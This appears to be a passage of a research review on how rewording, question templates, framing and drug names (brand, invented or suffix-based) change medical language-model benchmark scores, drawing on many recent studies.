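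The rewrites also contained invented details. About a third of the rewrites made from patient-voice accounts gave an age in years that the account did not contain, and many included a made-up measurement or dose. Of the invented values, 12% matched the original MedQA question. Some matches could be coincidence, since normal readings are similar, but others may have been memorized from the exam question.

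### Results from newer models

In November 2026, Xia tested frontier models, which Singh and colleagues had not done. Xia gave the models each of 400 hospital cases in six styles: neutral, very polite, low-education, anxious, dialect and highly health-literate. The models named the most likely diagnosis without seeing answer options. In Chinese, accuracy across the six styles ranged from 97.9% to 99.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 97.5% to 98.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 96.7% to 97.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The English results were similar.

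Every model answered every version three times, which shows how much answers vary without rewording. The wording of Gemini 4 Carbon's main diagnosis changed between the neutral and low-education versions in 22 cases (5.5%), and only in detail. Its three answers to an identical record were not all the same in 8.0% of cases, so rewording caused about as much variation as rerunning. Xia also found that whole outputs were about as similar across styles as across reruns, but the similarity measure counts shared words or pairs of characters and could miss a changed diagnosis in an otherwise similar text.

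The cases were fairly easy because they covered 35 common conditions with typical symptoms and complete information, and the models were told which hospital department the patient had visited, which narrows the possibilities a good deal. With that much information, a model might cope with a disturbance that would mislead it on a harder case. The results also do not rule out changes of almost 5 points in some styles for two less accurate models, GPT-6.2 Sol and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

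Even so, the low-education versions replaced medical terms with everyday words. A model that mainly matched textbook phrases to diagnoses should have done worse on them, but the frontier models did not.

Two small models in the study are a better comparison with the models Singh and colleagues tested. Gemma 3 4B answered 63.2% to 65.6% of cases correctly, depending on the style, and MedGemma 1.5 4B answered 54.1% to 57.5% correctly. Xia left both out of the main analysis because their answers varied so much between reruns, but most of that variation should average out over 1,200 answers per style. Style changed each model's accuracy by at most 3.4 points, even though neither was close to perfect. Model size therefore doesn't explain why one study found a large loss and the other did not.

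Differences in how the cases were retold are a more likely explanation, although the cases and tasks differed too. Xia's low-education and dialect versions in Chinese were about as long as the neutral one, while the patient accounts in the other study were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and usually contained new material. Everyday vocabulary may hurt a model's performance only slightly, and much less than a long personal story does.

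Slightly older frontier models were also fairly stable. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement across four equivalent prompts for GPT-5 (0.947) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.964), and much lower agreement for weaker models. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026) asked each model 15 questions about bird flu 30 times in the original wording and in five rephrasings. The answers were highly consistent overall, but consistency varied with the phrasing.

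A model trained on only one style of wording can still depend heavily on that style. *RetiJev* (2026) describes a small model that grades eye disease from written notes. After training on standard notes, it scored 99.6% on new cases in the same style, but 83.0% on paraphrased notes and 78.1% on paraphrases by a different language model. Testing only on standard notes would have missed this dependence on phrasing. Adding one paraphrase per training case mostly removed it, raising the last two scores to 99.5% and 97.4%. A larger model without this training scored 87.2% on standard notes and 84.7% on the first set of paraphrases.

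### Framing, urgency and first-person wording

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, kept the evidence the same and changed how the patient asked about it. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the abstracts of the clinical trials behind a published evidence review. They asked the questions in pairs, one positive ("Does X work for Y?") and one negative ("Does X not work for Y?"). Another model then judged whether each answer reported a higher, lower, unchanged or uncertain outcome with the treatment.

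The answers to the two questions agreed in 72.0% of pairs. When models answered the same positive question twice, their answers agreed in only 76.2% of pairs. Changing the framing therefore raised disagreement from 23.8% to 28.0%, so most of the disagreement would probably have occurred anyway. The framing effect was larger in four-turn conversations, where agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7%. Plain language made no detectable difference to the framing effect.

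Some of these pairs differ in more than wording. Asking for studies that show a treatment is good calls for different evidence than asking for studies that show it is harmful, and "My doctor says X won't work" adds an opinion. But the effect was largest for the pair "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?", which adds no opinion, although the negative version suggests that the treatment fails.

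In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) made smaller edits to diagnosis questions and gave them to GPT-4.1-mini without answer options. On 949 MedQA items, the model scored 59.9% with the original text. Rewriting the vignette in the first person barely changed the score, to 59.6%, but 15.2% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When a sentence about the patient's worry and sense of urgency was added, the model scored 58.7%, and 13.6% of answers switched. Results on the harder MedXpertQA were similar.

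Removing facts lowered accuracy far more, to 51.3% without the test results and vital signs and to 38.0% without the symptom history. The model was clearly using the clinical content, whatever effect the tone had.

Showing the answer options raised MedQA accuracy from 59.9% to 82.1%, a much larger change than either tone edit produced. If the model had guessed at random on the questions it got wrong without options, its accuracy would have risen only to about 70%, even with only four options. The rest of the gain could come from recognising the right diagnosis, ruling out distractors or using cues in the options. On MedXpertQA, showing the options added only 3.9 points.

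Li and colleagues also had a model rewrite 2,697 real patient messages in neutral clinical language. Five models then listed possible diagnoses for both versions. Their lists for the neutral versions were shorter and had a larger share of plausible diagnoses, but missed more of the most likely and most dangerous conditions. Clinical rewording therefore had mixed results on patient messages, although it helped on exam questions. The reference diagnoses came from other language models, and two clinicians who checked 50 messages agreed that the reference list omitted a dangerous condition for 20% of them.

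### Flips that cancel out

The first-person edit barely changed average accuracy because almost as many answers flipped from wrong to right as from right to wrong. GPT-4.1-mini was deliberately run with random sampling, so its answers could change even when the wording didn't. Without a baseline from rerunning the same questions, we cannot attribute the 15.2% to the first-person wording.

| Study | Edit | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers that differed | Difference on rerunning |
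|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Patient voices | −9.6 | About 32% | No baseline |
| Li and colleagues | First person, MedQA | −0.3 | 15.2% | No baseline |
| Li and colleagues | Urgency, MedQA | −1.2 | 13.6% | No baseline |
| Yun and colleagues | Positive or negative framing | Not measured | 28.0% | 23.8% |
| Xia, Gemini 4 Carbon | Low-education wording | About 1 at most | 5.5% | Up to 8.0% |

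The 32% is estimated from the reported agreement between voices (0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), assuming that answers are spread evenly over four letters. The 9.6-point loss does not need a rerun baseline in the same way, because random changes would not consistently favour the clinical voice in all 12 models.

Studies of medical images also find that accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrasing questions about pathology slides had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four systems but changed 8% to 23% of their answers. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that most changes were from one wrong answer to another.

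On general questions, rewording changes answers more often than rerunning the same prompt. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared the two in four models on three question sets, and rewording changed correctness more often in 11 of the 12 combinations. On TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, two answers by Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% with different wordings. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often got at least one paraphrase of a question right even when they failed others, so they seemed to have the knowledge but not to retrieve it every time.

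## Do models generalise to question templates they have not seen?

In the rewording studies, researchers rewrote each patient case separately. Many biomedical question sets are instead made by inserting names from a database into a short list of templates, so the training data may contain the same sentence thousands of times with different names. A high score on new questions from the same templates doesn't show that the model can answer a doctor or biologist who phrases the question differently.

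### Why generated questions repeat themselves

Biomedical databases store facts as links between two names, for example that metformin treats type 2 diabetes. To turn these facts into questions, a developer needs a template, a question with a gap for a name, for each kind of link, or relation. In *DrKGC* (2025), which describes a system for predicting missing links, a language model writes the template from the relation's name, a description of it and a few sample facts. A program then fills the gap with one name after another. With one template for each direction of a relation, a database with 20 relations yields 40 templates, however many facts it holds.

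emrQA, a set of questions about hospital patients' notes, was built in a similar way. Its developers turned physicians' questions into templates and filled the gaps with drugs, tests and problems that experts had already marked in the notes. *Clinical Reading Comprehension* (Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun, 2020) reports that the largest part of emrQA has 904,592 questions but only 139 templates, about 6,500 questions per template. A model trained on 5% of these questions did about as well as one trained on all of them.

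A model can use a repeated question template as a shortcut when the template predicts something about the answer, as in PubMedQA's machine-generated supplement, where nearly every answer is yes. A template can also reveal the subject of the question. If every training question that starts "What is the standard treatment for" is about an infection, the model can answer with an antibiotic without using the name of the disease.

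### Separating new templates from new facts

A test question can use a fact that was absent from training, a template that was absent, or both. A crossed design tests every combination of seen and unseen facts and templates. Suppose a developer trains a model on yes/no questions of the form "Does drug X treat disease Y?" and holds out the template "Is drug X a treatment for disease Y?" along with some drug-disease pairs. The accuracies below are invented.

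| | Template seen in training | New template |
|---|---|---|
| Fact seen in training | 92% | 60% |
| New fact | 88% | 57% |

The score falls by 4 points when only the facts are new, by 32 when only the template is new, and by 35 when both are new. When the facts are already new, a new template lowers the score by a further 31 points. On average, the template therefore accounts for 31.5 of the 35 points lost, or 90%.

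If half the right answers are yes, guessing would score 50%, so the model's lead over chance shrinks from 42 percentage points to 10 when only the template changes. A developer who tested the model on new facts but familiar templates would report 88% and conclude that it generalises well.

The seen and unseen templates must ask the same thing. "Is drug X approved for disease Y?" can have a different answer from "Is drug X used to treat disease Y?", because doctors often prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. A new template may also be harder to understand. To check this, the developer can rotate the templates so that each one is in the training data in some runs and new in others.

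Even when only the template changes, a drop in accuracy has two possible causes. The model may have learned to associate the old template with an answer, or it may know the facts but fail to recognise the same question in another form. Only the first is a shortcut, but in both cases the score on familiar templates is a poor guide to how the model will do on questions other people write.

### Direct tests on clinical notes and tables

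Few studies have tested biomedical question answering on held-out templates. The three clearest date from 2020 to 2022 and used models far smaller than current ones.

*Entity-Enriched Neural Models for Clinical Question Answering* (Rawat, Weng and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a clean test. emrQA has several templates for each kind of question. Those for a drug's dose include "What is the dosage of [drug]?" and "How much [drug] does the patient take per day?" The team put 70% of the templates for each kind of question in the training set and kept the rest for validation and testing. The test also used patients' notes that the model had not seen. For comparison, the team trained the same model on all the templates and gave it the same test.

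ClinicalBERT had to mark the answer within a sentence from the notes. Its score, which measures the overlap between the words it marked and the correct ones, was 82.3 when it had seen the test templates in training and 74.8 when it had not. This comparison corresponds to the bottom row of the crossed design, but the loss is 7.6 points instead of 31. Holding out templates also shrank the training set by a third, but that probably matters little because Yue and colleagues found that a small fraction of emrQA is enough for training.

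Rawat and colleagues also gave a model information about medical concepts and trained it to produce a formal version of each question, which is the same for every template with that meaning. It scored 79.9 on the new templates, recovering about two-thirds of the loss, although part of the gain could come from the model being better at the task in general.

Scores fell further in another emrQA test. Yue and colleagues took their best reading program, which scored 94.9 on the ordinary test questions, and tried it on notes from a different source, with questions from medical experts. It scored 71.6 on questions like those in emrQA, 57.3 on paraphrased ones and 35.4 on new ones. If the groups were otherwise equally hard, the unfamiliar notes lowered the score by about 23 points and the paraphrasing by another 14, so the change of material had a larger effect than the change of wording, the reverse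 of the invented example. The drop on new questions is harder to interpret because those questions asked for different information.

In *BioTABQA*, Luo, Saxena and colleagues (2022) found hardly any loss in score on unseen templates. They split a textbook on diagnosis into 513 tables of diseases, symptoms and signs, and wrote 22 question templates, such as "I have symptom A, what disease do I have?" They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 17 of the templates and tested it on the other five, using three different divisions of the templates. The average score fell from 86% to 84% in one division and from 89% to 88% in another, and did not change in the third. For a version that also received a written instruction with each question, the change ranged from −5 to +2 points.

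These templates did not all ask the same thing, however. In the first division, the five held-out templates named only one or two symptoms or signs, while the training templates named two to four, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of new wording. The test also included the table with the answer, so a model could do well by finding the row with the symptoms in the question.

Replacing the instructions with random words lowered accuracy on two held-out templates, from 93% to 89% and from 92% to 85%, but slightly raised it on two familiar ones. The instructions seem to have helped only when the template was new. But an instruction written for a different template worked almost as well as the right one, so the model may not have been using much of what the instructions meant.

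In all three studies, the answer was in a text or table that came with the question. Yue and colleagues found that 98 of 100 sampled emrQA answers contained the key phrase from the question. The studies therefore show that small models can partly depend on templates when they look up an answer, but they do not show whether a current model can apply its knowledge of a drug or disease when the template is new.

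### Templates tied to a subject

With most current models, outside researchers don't know which templates were in the training data, so they cannot tell which ones are new. One solution is to deliberately make a model depend on certain templates and study the effects. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, using general facts from Wikipedia about countries, people, organisations and creative works.

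A template here is a sequence of parts of speech that appears often, whatever the exact words. For example, "Where is Paris located?" and "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" share a template because both consist of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb form, in that order.

The team wrote deliberately vague sentences for 17 relations, such as a place's country or a book's genre. The sentences for each relation shared a part-of-speech sequence that no other relation used. A place and its country, for example, appeared in the sentence "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The team then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples and asked each one to supply the missing name.

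The test used five versions of each prompt. The exact version kept the wording used in training. The synonym version replaced key words with words of similar meaning, and the antonym version replaced them with opposites. The disfluent version filled the same part-of-speech sequence with random words, producing nonsense. The paraphrase kept the meaning but changed the grammar. The researchers also put names from one subject into another subject's template, for example a place and its country into the template for genres. The results below are for the largest model, OLMo 2 13B Instruct, and the examples are simplified illustrations from the study.

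| Version | Illustration | Own subject's template | Another subject's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Each score is the share of prompts for which the model gave the original answer, so a high score on the antonym version is a failure. The model gave the original answer 93% of the time even though the sentence now had the opposite meaning. Using a template from another subject lowered the model's score on the exact version from 0.94 to 0.40. The two smaller models' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.42 and from 0.92 to 0.51, so the larger model was no more robust to the change.

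Memory of the pairs cannot explain this, because a model that had only learned to answer "France" whenever it saw "Paris" would have done so in any template. Grammar alone cannot explain it either, because the disfluent version has the same part-of-speech sequence as the exact one, yet the model scored only 0.13 on it. The model's answer apparently depended on a fluent sentence close to the one it had trained on, and whether that sentence affirmed or denied the link had little effect.

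This correlation was built into the training data, where each relation had its own template. The vague wording did not state the relation, so the template was often the best evidence of whether the answer should be a country or a genre, and it was sensible for the model to learn to use it. Putting a place into the genre template then produced a sentence with no single right completion, and a careful human reader might not have answered "France" either. The experiment shows that a model can learn to rely this heavily on templates when doing so helps it predict the training data, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

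Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in existing models, using prompts from a public training collection built from fixed templates. When judging the mood of tweets, GPT-4o scored 0.69 with the synonym versions of some templates and 0.36 with the synonym versions of others. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.85 and 0.48. They called the GPT-4o result speculative because they could not confirm that the model had been trained on the collection.

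A bigger flaw is that the study counted a template as belonging to the subject if the model answered correctly with the exact wording, and as foreign if it answered incorrectly. A model will usually score lower on close synonyms of a prompt it has just failed than on those of a prompt it got right, whether or not the template is connected to a subject. This part of the study is therefore weak evidence that existing models have the problem. It also included no reasoning models and no biomedical questions.

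### Removing the specifics

A template-only control is a partial-input test that checks more directly whether a template carries an answer. The researcher replaces the names in an item with blanks, leaving only the sentence pattern, and looks at what the model still answers.

Suppose a model scores 85% on questions of the form "Does drug X treat disease Y?", and the correct answer to 80% of them is yes. If the model always answers yes when the drug and disease names are removed, it scores 80% from the template alone, and the names add only 5 points. Using equal numbers of questions with yes and no answers would lower the template-only score to 50% and show more clearly how much the names contribute.

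Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?*, ran such a control on 49,000 facts from three databases. They wrote one sentence for each of 36 relations and had models fill in the missing name, as in "The treatment for arthritis is ___". They then hid the subject (here, the disease) as well, leaving "The treatment for ___ is ___". For each relation, they compared the model's most frequent answers with the probabilities it assigned when the subject was hidden. The correlation was above 0.6 for all the language models, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

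The best model, Bio-LM, which was trained on biomedical articles, put headache or pain high on its list of symptoms for several unrelated tumours. Its first answer was right for only 3.0% of the facts from one database and 8.3% from another. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 11.1% and 9.7%. On the third database, Bio-LM scored 10.6%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 5.8%.

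Even a model that knew every disease perfectly could show a high correlation, because pain is a common symptom and "pain" is also a sensible guess when the disease is hidden. A fairer test would compare the model's correlation with that of the true answers. Bio-LM was also clearly using the subject some of the time, since it suggested antiviral drugs for influenza and antibiotics for Haverhill fever, a bacterial infection. The stronger evidence that it depends on the template is that, on two databases, it did no better than always giving the most common answer.

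The study also shows why stable answers can mislead. When Sung and colleagues replaced each subject with a synonym, such as "joint inflammation" for "arthritis", the accuracy of BERT, a general language model from 2018, varied least. But BERT also depended most on the template, and its accuracy hardly changed because it made little use of the disease's name.

These models are old, and the control needs adjusting for current ones. A chat model may reply that the question is incomplete, as GPT-4o usually did when an image was missing. The researcher could instead use made-up names or names from another item, so the sentence still looks like an ordinary question.

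### One guideline, several templates

Newer models also score differently on different templates. In *From Guidelines to Guarantees*, Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture (2025) turned a World Health Organization handbook on childhood illness into a network of more than 300 links between conditions and their symptoms, treatments, severity and time until a follow-up visit. A physician experienced in using the guidelines in sub-Saharan Africa built the network by hand because automatic tools missed the logic of the handbook's flowcharts.

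A program used the links to generate 432 four-option questions of five types, with four templates for each type, varying the child's age and the wrong options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each answered 72% correctly, o4-mini 71%, GPT-OSS-20B 61%, and MedGemma 4B 51%.

The models scored lowest, between 14% and 57%, on the template "When should a child with this condition return for follow-up?", with an age and a condition filled in. They scored between 50% and 90% on one of the templates about symptoms, but this difference isn't evidence about the effect of wording, because the two templates test different knowledge. A better comparison for the lowest-scoring template is the models' scores on all follow-up questions, which ranged from 41% to 62%.

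The gap is then much smaller, and it is based on only 29 follow-up questions, about seven per template. The range from 14% to 57% is consistent with one to four correct answers out of seven. A model that gets half of all follow-up questions right would get at most one of seven right about 6% of the time, so with four templates and five models, at least one score that low would be unsurprising.

The same template was the hardest for every model, but this may be due to the facts it was used with rather than its wording. The models all answered the same questions, and the study appears to have used each template with different facts. If the seven questions using that template happened to cover the less familiar follow-up schedules, all five models would have done badly whatever the wording. Asking all 29 questions through all four templates would separate the two explanations and take only 116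 questions. Lundin and colleagues conclude that phrasing significantly affects performance, but the follow-up results do not establish this. Their advice to average over several templates is still sensible.

This also tests sensitivity to templates rather than generalisation to new ones, because any of the four sentences might resemble something in a model's training data. The handbook has been public since 2014.

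### New genes and cells, familiar wording

Researchers who test predictions about genes have been more careful about what is new in their tests. Biologists run experiments in which they turn down one gene in a cell and measure how the others respond. *Contextualizing Biological Perturbation Experiments Through Language* (Wu, Littman and colleagues, 2025) converts the results into PerturbQA, a set of questions such as whether turning down gene P changes the activity of gene G.

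They put 75% of the altered genes in the training set and the rest in the test set. The genes whose response the model has to predict can appear in both. Some genes respond to almost any disturbance, so a model could take a shortcut by learning which ones. The team therefore scored each responding gene separately and averaged the results. The score is the chance that a model ranks a real change above a non-change for the same gene. Guessing gives 0.5, and knowing that a gene often responds does not help.

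Llama 3 8B scored between 0.48 and 0.52 with plain prompts, and between 0.58 and 0.61 with summaries of what is known about the genes and the results of similar experiments. Averaging the results of those experiments, without a language model, scored between 0.55 and 0.64.

In *Enhancing Biological Reasoning in LLMs via Synthetic Reasoning Traces*, Phillips, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the same size on explanations that o4-mini had written for known results. Their model, SynthPert, scored between 0.70 and 0.79 on the same task. Familiarity with the question format is unlikely to explain this gain, since a model trained on the questions and answers without explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60.

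SynthPert was also tested on a cell type held out of its training. Its accuracy in saying whether a gene's activity went up, down or stayed the same was 89% in the ordinary test and 87% in the unseen cells. These scores are high partly because about 85% of the genes stay the same. If the three outcomes are weighted equally, the reported results give accuracies of about 55% and 51%, compared with 33% for guessing. The model still generalises to the new cells, but it found only 16% of the genes that went up.

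*PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough design. It tested every combination of familiar and unfamiliar cells with familiar and unfamiliar kinds of intervention, separately for drugs and for changes to genes. Two further tests measured generalisation from genes to drugs and from single changes to combinations. The team's trained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 70.4% across the ten tests, weighting the three outcomes equally. For drugs, it scored 77.2% when both the cells and the kind of drug were familiar, 72.1% when only the cells were unfamiliar, 66.8% when only the kind of drug was unfamiliar, and 68.0% when both were unfamiliar. For changes to genes, it did about as well in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, without special training, scored 43.7% on a smaller version of the test.

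None of the three studies describes keeping some question wordings out of training and testing the model on them. The closest is a task in which Phillips and colleagues told SynthPert that a gene had changed and asked only for the direction. This changed the question as well as the wording, so we cannot tell from the result what effect the wording had. Kim and colleagues suggest trying other ways of wording their explanations, because the language model that wrote them may have used a style that favours similar models.

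If the same sentence comes with all the possible outcomes, a fixed template cannot reveal the answers in these sets, so the scores do not come from template shortcuts of the PubMedQA kind. But they cover only the left-hand column of the crossed design. The trained models might do much worse when a biologist phrases the question differently, and part of their lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could come from practice with the format. Writing a second version of the test questions would require no new experiments, because the answers come from existing measurements.

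## Which words carry the answer?

Word-level ablation tests which words in a sentence a model's answer depends on. The researcher deletes a word or replaces it with a real or invented one, then compares the model's answers. The rest of the sentence stays the same, whereas a template test changes the sentence around a name.

In the invented case of the man with high potassium, deleting "lisinopril" removes a fact. If a model used that fact, the deletion should lower its confidence that the second drug was spironolactone. Replacing "lisinopril" with Zestril, a brand name for the same drug, should make no difference. Replacing it with "zumopril", a made-up name, leaves only the ending -pril, which marks lisinopril's class of blood-pressure drugs. If the model's confidence is the same with zumopril as with lisinopril, the model may be relying on the ending, or it may never have used the drug's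 name at all, in which case deleting the name should not have lowered its confidence either.

These edits also change the questions in unintended ways. Deleting words produces text that no examiner or patient would write, a synonym is often rarer than the original word, and a question about an invented drug has a false premise.

### Brand names for generic names

Exam questions nearly always use a drug's generic name, such as ibuprofen, while patients often use a brand name, such as Advil. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, replaced generic names with brand names in MedQA and MedMCQA. They took the names from a US drug vocabulary, and a physician picked one brand for each of 525 drugs. A program made the swaps, and two physicians removed questions where a swap had caused an error. Early versions had,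 for example, given an injected drug the brand name of a skin preparation or replaced only half of a combination drug's name. The final test had 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average across 23 models. Llama 3 70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%, and GPT-4o from 90.4% to 87.4%. Some figures for commercial models look wrong, since GPT-3.5 Turbo is listed at 97.3% despite being a much weaker model than GPT-4o.

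Larger models could match brand names to generic names more than 97% of the time when asked directly, so an inability to match the names does not explain the losses. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized test questions. They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for eight-word sequences from the questions, and report overlap for 99.2% of the MedQA test set and 34.1% of MedMCQA. But the models lost more on MedMCQA, where Llama 3 70B dropped 11.5 points, compared with 2.4 on MedQA. The team's explanation is roughly that a model may still recognise a memorized MedQA vignette when one name has changed. If so, the larger losses are poor evidence of memorization, because they occurred where there was less to memorize.

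A simpler explanation is that the drug's name may be most of the useful information in MedMCQA's short questions. Brand names are also much rarer in training text. In Dolma, the median generic name appears 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. A model can match two names to the same drug and still retrieve less about the drug from the rarer name.

The clearest sign of dependence on familiar wording comes from models with extra medical training. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B scored 85% on the original questions and 70% after the familiar names were swapped out, while the ordinary version fell from 60% to 53%. The fine-tuned model's lead shrank by about a third, from 25 points to 17.

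### Drugs that do not exist

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, started from 653 real drugs that the American Medical Association lists as examples of standard name parts, mostly endings. For each drug, they made an invented name with the real ending and another in which both parts were invented. Ampicillin, an antibiotic, became "dimicillin" and "dimiglimto". The team used Google to check that the invented drugs did not exist.

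One task was the multiple-choice question "What is dimicillin?" The options were the definition that fits the name's ending, definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". The other task was an open question, such as whether dimicillin is effective for a bacterial infection, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the answer treated the drug as real.

Ten models were tested on invented drug names. Overall, they gave the definition of the matching drug class, or treated the drug as real, more often when the name had a real ending than when it was fully invented. On the multiple-choice task, larger models did this more than small ones. It also happened when the ending was attached to an everyday word, as in "tablecillin". Two models trained for medicine, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, often discussed even fully invented names like dimiglimto as real medicines. Asking models to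 reason first made them more cautious, but they also rejected a few more of the real drugs.

Testing a model on an invented drug shows only how it answers when the ending of the name is its only clue. Mo and colleagues varied both parts of each name to find out how much the ending matters for real drugs. Here is the design, with made-up values for the probability the model gives to the right definition.

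| | Real ending | Invented ending |
|---|---|---|
| Real beginning | ampicillin: 0.90 | ampiglimto: 0.30 |
| Invented beginning | dimicillin: 0.70 | dimiglimto: 0.20 |

The real name raises the probability by 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 over a meaningless one. Three scores divide up this gain. The ending score is the share that the real ending produces by itself:

(0.70 − 0.20)/0.70 ≈ 0.71.

The beginning, or stem, score is the share that the real beginning produces by itself:

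(0.30 − 0.20)/0.70 ≈ 0.14.

The whole-name score is the share that appears only when the two real parts occur together:

(0.90 − 0.70 − 0.30 + 0.20)/0.70 ≈ 0.14.

The three scores sum to one, apart from rounding, because the whole-name score is one minus the other two. The team averaged each score over ten sets of invented parts for each drug. They classed a drug as ending-driven, beginning-driven or whole-name if the corresponding score was at least 0.1 above the others, and as mixed otherwise. If the real name did not reliably raise the probability by more than 0.1, they classed the drug as having no signal. The drug in the example would be ending-driven.

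This analysis needs the model's probabilities, so the team ran it on small open models, including OLMo 3 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

| Number of drugs | OLMo, definitions | Qwen, definitions | OLMo, open questions | Qwen, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending-driven | 120 | 206 | 80 | 110 |
| Whole-name | 115 | 157 | 172 | 187 |
| Beginning-driven | 11 | 9 | 34 | 60 |
| Mixed | 23 | 31 | 33 | 38 |
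| No signal | 384 | 250 | 334 | 258 |

On the definition questions, OLMo answered correctly for 74% of the ending-driven drugs and 76% of the whole-name drugs, and Qwen for 80% and 79%. Accuracy alone therefore does not distinguish the two groups. On the open questions, which ask about a drug's use, the whole name mattered more and the ending less.

For both models, the largest group is drugs with no signal. Many of these drugs are obscure, and 122 of the 653 names appear fewer than 100 times in OLMo's training text. The rule also puts a drug in this group if its results vary a lot between the ten sets. But OLMo picked the right definition for only 21% of its no-signal drugs, so it seems not to have learned most of them.

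Mo and colleagues also used activation patching to look for the effect of the ending inside the models. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. The researchers ran the model on a fully invented name, replaced one token's numbers at one layer with those from a run on an invented name with a real ending, and measured how much the probability of the expected answer rose. They did this for 168 cases with 56 endings.

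The replacement had a strong effect at the last token of the drug's name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Numbers from names with a real beginning and an invented ending had much less effect. The model apparently extracts the class from the ending early and passes it to the last token of the prompt, where it produces the answer. The first location is expected, because a model that reads from left to right cannot use the ending before reaching it. More usefully, the effects in the early and middle layers already distinguished the two kinds of drug. For ending-driven drugs, numbers from the real name had about the same effect as numbers from an invented name with the same ending, while for whole-name drugs the real name had a larger effect.

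In a further experiment on OLMo, the team found a single direction in the layer 8 activations that controls this behaviour. Shifting the activations one way along it made the model answer "non-existent drug" for 84% of the invented names it had confidently defined. Shifting them the other way made it define 76% of those it had confidently rejected.

### Whether using a drug's ending is knowledge

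The World Health Organization standardises many of these endings so that a name conveys the drug's class. Knowing that names in -cillin belong to antibiotics related to penicillin is pharmacological knowledge, and a pharmacist would use it in the same way with an unfamiliar name. Ai2, which develops OLMo, makes a similar point in *When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026), saying that relying on endings is not necessarily a problem, because they often carry real information, but becomes a concern when the class replaces knowledge of the particular drug.

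Whether a drug name's ending is a surface cue therefore depends on what the question is meant to test. A model can legitimately use the ending to identify the drug's class, but the class may not be enough to judge whether the drug suits a certain patient, because drugs with the same ending can differ.

For example, OLMo described antazoline, an antihistamine used in eye drops for allergies, as a drug that narrows blood vessels. Naphazoline, which has the same ending, does narrow them. OLMo also said antazoline was not a standard treatment for allergic conjunctivitis, an allergy of the eye. Antazoline's ending score was 2.27, meaning that invented names with the same ending generally drew a stronger "yes" to the question than antazoline did. Similarly, OLMo credited seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, with the targets and trial results of other drugs ending in -ciclib. It correctly described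 minocycline and zolpidem, which both have high whole-name scores.

These four examples were chosen, so we cannot infer from them how often OLMo confuses real drugs in this way. The team checked 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real, and 55 of them contained facts that belonged to an actual medicine.

Models also seem to rely on the ending partly because they have learned little about some drugs, much as a person would rely on the name of a drug they had never heard of. On the definition questions, OLMo's ending scores tended to be higher for drugs that were rarer in its training text, but the link was weak (a rank correlation of −0.21), and there was no significant link on the open questions.

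"Non-existent drug" may not be the best answer for dimicillin, because the name follows the naming rules and could belong to a drug approved after the model's training ended. A careful pharmacist might reply that it sounds like a penicillin but they don't know it. The models were seldom this careful. Among the open answers that treated an invented drug with a real ending as real, only 1.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's expressed any uncertainty, compared with 27.1% of OLMo's and 33.6% of Meditron's. Mo and colleagues did not give the names to pharmacists, so there is no human rate for comparison.

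The models also usually didn't mention the ending when they had to explain a choice. For 70 ending-driven drugs under their real names, three models together gave 172 correct definitions and mentioned the ending in 7 of them. When the beginning was invented and only the ending could have helped, they gave 109 matching definitions and mentioned the ending in 22.

### Chinese medicines that sound like their ingredients

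A name can mislead more easily when nobody designed it to be informative. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, asked eight models for the ingredients of 220 traditional medicines from China's official pharmacopoeia. The tablets in the title contain no snow. Antelope Horn Capsules do contain antelope horn, but BianCang, a model trained for Chinese medicine, listed it as the only ingredient when there are ten. The other ingredients that models listed tended to be common herbs. Liquorice is in 55 of the 220 medicines, but BianCang listed it in 153.

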